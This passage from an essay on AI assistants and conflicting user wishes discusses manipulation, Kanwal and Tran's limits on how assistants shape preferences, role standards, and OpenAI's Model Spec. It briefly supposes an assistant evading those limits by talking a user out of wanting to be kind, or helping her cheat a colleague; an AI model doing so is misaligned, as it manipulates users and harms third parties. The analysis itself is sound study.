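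One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a plan depends on making someone believe something false or on abusing their trust. This is more accurate than asking whether the plan would still work if the other person knew about it. That test handles Maya's case correctly, since her evidence would be just as good if her colleague knew she was preparing it, while the fake friendship would collapse. But it also rules out plans that aren't exploitation. A house buyer, for example, usually needs to keep the highest price she would pay secret from the seller.

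Skills are harder to judge than plans. Someone who learns to notice when a colleague is anxious can use that skill to comfort him or to pick the moment when he is easiest to push around. An assistant can't control which she does, just as a teacher of negotiation can't. Refusing to teach any such skills would fail people who need them to protect themselves from manipulation, so an assistant can reasonably teach them freely and look more closely at plans with a named target.

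The assistant also hears only Maya's side. Her colleague may have told his own assistant that she takes credit for his work. Maya's assistant could suggest steps that would be fair whoever is right, such as asking their manager to record who did what.

The same approach works for Daniel, the manager who wanted to become ruthless. An assistant could teach him to give clear warnings and stick to deadlines. It should be slower to help him dismiss the employee whose husband is ill, since most of the harm would fall on her.

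### Setting limits on how wishes form

These rules mostly concern one decision at a time. Kanwal and Tran consider effects over months, and argue that any assistant will affect what people want if they use it for long enough. In their model, the system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, using only courses of action that stay within certain limits. They propose four limits in addition to the one on total influence described earlier.

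| Limit | Requirement | What it could mean for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a set amount | The assistant avoids tactics that help her career but leave her ashamed week after week |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, her dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a set amount | She wouldn't much prefer another course that had been readily available |
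| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect what she wants don't tend to grow | The assistant doesn't encourage a false belief that only schemers get promoted |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | It suggests a step she can take back |

Suppose a designer sets the first limit at a total of 3 and scores the conflict between Maya's career goals and her wish to be kind at 0.5 a week. If every week counts equally, the assistant can give the same advice for six weeks and then has to change it. The designer may instead count later conflict less than earlier conflict.

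The limit on factual errors could matter a good deal in Maya's case. If she wants to be cunning because she thinks everyone above her schemed their way up, the assistant could point to people who didn't. Kanwal and Tran report that correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. They restrict this limit to facts, so it wouldn't entitle the assistant to correct her moral views.

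The assistant could get around two of the limits by talking Maya out of wanting to be kind. Her wishes would no longer conflict, and she might well endorse the change. The main protection would then be the limit on total influence, which depends on how much influence the designer allows and what the designer compares it with. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are partly moral and that other sets of limits are possible.

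The model also leaves out Maya's colleague. The system is designed for the well-being of one person, and Kanwal and Tran leave people's effects on each other for later work. An assistant could satisfy all five limits while helping a contented Maya cheat her colleague.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, not simply the preferences of whoever is using it. For an assistant that helps with all parts of life, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that everyone with a stake in the system's behaviour should help negotiate these standards, and that would include people like Maya's colleague.

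A good human assistant who heard both of Maya's requests would probably remind her of the first, help her prepare for the promotion, and refuse to spy on her rival. He wouldn't secretly rewrite her emails to make her seem nicer. He wouldn't need to know which wish was deeper, because the limits on what he does come from his job. Such limits are useful when a person's preferences conflict or change, because it is then unclear what matching them would mean, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

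The right response also depends on the system's role. A kindness coach could challenge Maya about Thursday's request, since she hired it to do that. A negotiation tutor could ignore Monday's wish unless she brought it up. An assistant that her employer provides to the whole office also serves her colleague, which is a further reason for it not to help either of them against the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that theories of rational choice include no test of which preferences are acceptable. Someone who always wanted to exploit everyone would be more consistent than Maya. If the standards for its role forbid helping with such a wish, a system can refuse without pretending that the person is confused.

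The proposal's weakness is that general-purpose assistants have existed for only a few years, and people disagree about what a good one would do. Doctors and lawyers have had much longer to work out their duties. Reasonable people also differ on how much manoeuvring is normal in an office. Role standards can settle what an assistant must not do, but they leave open much of how it should help Maya, because a good assistant still has to find out what she wants.

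### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI has written down standards of this kind, although it decides on them itself after inviting comments. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, who here would presumably include Maya's colleague.

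The new version gives some guidance on remembered wishes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Maya's assistant could similarly say, "You told me on Monday that you wanted to be kinder, so I've put the friendlier approaches first. Shall I leave that out?" This would avoid the worst fault in following a long-term wish, which is doing it without telling the person.

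As the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the document also warns against a model that obeys instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and equally against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user might regret an angry email, the model can say so and help the user think it through. It should not treat its prediction of what the user might later conclude as "a decision the user has already made". On this view, the assistant may remind Maya of Monday's wish but should not enforce it.

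thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. Maya's is a hard case. She has neither told the assistant to put kindness first nor said that Thursday's request is an exception, so the guidance supports raising the question but does not say how far to press it.

The rules are clearer about instructions than about wishes. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict, but the model should assume earlier context is still relevant when plausible. Maya's "I want to be kinder" isn't an instruction, so Thursday's request doesn't cancel it. The assistant can still take it into account as information about her, without treating it as a ban on tactics.

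Suppose that on Monday she had instead said, "Don't help me scheme against anyone at work, even if I ask." thezvi describes how the new version would handle a similar instruction not to let a user buy sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a cake without mentioning the instruction, the model checks first. If the user says to go ahead despite the instruction, it buys the cake. thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least make the rule harder to cancel.

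Firmer rules would suit someone who knows her own weak moments, since a single sentence is a weak barrier to someone who is angry. But Monday may have been when Maya was in an unusual mood, and a rule she couldn't cancel would leave her stuck with what she decided then. A delay might work in either case. She could tell the assistant to wait a day before helping with anything that breaks her rule or accepting any change to it. If she still wanted the tactics on Friday, she could have them, subject to the same limits on harming her colleague.

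Such rules only describe what the company is aiming for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the document. It also compares the approach with that of Anthropic, a rival that guides its model, Claude, with a written constitution. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model with a kind character might be quicker to encourage kindness in its users, but it need not be, just as a kind teacher can teach pupils to win at poker.

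A developer should tell people if its assistant favours some changes of character over others, whichever approach it takes. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. If Maya knew that her assistant was more willing to help her become kinder than more cunning, she could take that into account when reading its advice, or take Thursday's request elsewhere.
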